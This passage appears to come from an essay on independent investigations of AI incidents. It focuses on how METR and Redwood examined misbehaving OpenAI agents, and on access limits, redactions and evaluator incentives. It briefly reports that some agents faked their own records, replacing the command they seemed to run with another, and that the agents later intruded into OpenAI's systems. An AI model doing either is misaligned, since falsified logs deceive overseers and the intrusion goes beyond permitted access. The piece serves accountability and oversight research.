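The extra data changed the findings. The evaluators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had faked parts of their own records, replacing the command they appeared to run with a different one. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much data the evaluators could process per minute from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) to 180 million and then 400 million. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis.

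OpenAI widened access after the evaluators pointed out gaps, which is evidence against the view that only agreeable evaluators get more access. It may have done so partly because the parties had agreed at the start that the evaluators could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work. If the evaluators had reported seeing only a third of the evidence, their report would have been of little use to OpenAI. OpenAI was also still investigating the incident and may simply have collected more evidence by mid-August.

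The inquiry still fell short of what METR thinks such investigations need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, the evaluators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The agreed scope also excluded the causes in training, OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

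OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The evaluators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, and wanted the law to require it if companies refuse.

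### How evaluators describe their own restraint

METR says the wish for future cooperation influenced its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting its report about Hugging Face, because a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stands by its claims and conclusions, and says OpenAI answered its questions openly.

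This is the ratchet effect from the evaluator's side. OpenAI had volunteered to give outsiders access, and METR did not want the report to discourage others from doing the same. METR's restraint could benefit the public if it leads to more investigations, since a slightly softer report may be better than none. But readers can't judge the trade-off, because they don't know which sentences METR would otherwise have written differently.

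METR was also slow to dispute redactions in its spring assessment of four companies. It says its need for good relationships affected this choice, among others, and calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose. A reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. In the condition above, this means METR has a large *v* and the company a small one, so METR faces most of the pressure to compromise.

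Redwood Research depends less on official access. Its leader, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that losing its official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An organization in that position can be blunter, and one with other sources of income resembles the rating agency that Mathis and colleagues expect to stay honest. On Hugging Face, however, Greenblatt worked under contract to METR, so Redwood's independence did not remove METR's concern from the joint report.

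Shlegeris also describes a problem for evaluators that assess companies without their cooperation. If an evaluator makes its best guess about what a company won't show, a company that is doing worse than the guess gains by hiding the fact. If the evaluator marks companies down for withholding access, they have a reason to grant it, but its scores no longer reflect what it believes. AI Lab Watch, which rates AI developers, initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. A low score can still be useful if the evaluator states separately how much of it reflects missing evidence, so that employees who know the facts don't mistake a penalty for an ignorant guess.
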